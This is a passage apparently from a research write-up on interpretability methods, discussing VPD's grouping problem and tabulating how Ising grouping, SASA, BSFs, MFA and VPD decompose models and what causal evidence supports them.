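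The method produces many small parts, and researchers then have to cluster the ones that work together, so they still face a grouping problem. A rotation might be spread over several parts, just as a circle is spread over several features. In the post announcing VPD, narrated by LessWrong (Curated & Popular) (2026), the researchers called the general approach more or less ready for use on larger models. A good test would be layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B, where 28 neurons do most of the layer's addition. If the method works there, it should group those neurons' weights by period without being given the periods.

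The table compares the most fully tested methods. For those that decompose activations, the causal evidence shows at most that the recovered unit affects the output, not what operation the network performs on that unit.

| Method | Unit found | Labels needed | Largest tests | Evidence of causal use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ising grouping | A group of SAE features | None to form groups | Llama 3.1 8B | None for the groups; steering used averages of labelled activations |
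| SASA | A block of directions, six in GPT-2 | None to train; some to choose a block for steering | Mistral 7B | Adding or removing a block changes the probability of month and weekday names |
| BSFs | A block, using about three dimensions on average in DINOv3 | None to train | DINOv3 and SDXL | Moving within a block changes the generated image |
| MFA | A region with a centre and ten directions | None to train; some to choose parts for swaps | Llama 3.1 8B | Swaps change answers, and steering changes topics |
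| VPD | A part of the weights | None to train | A small language model | Removing parts and editing weights by hand change behaviour |
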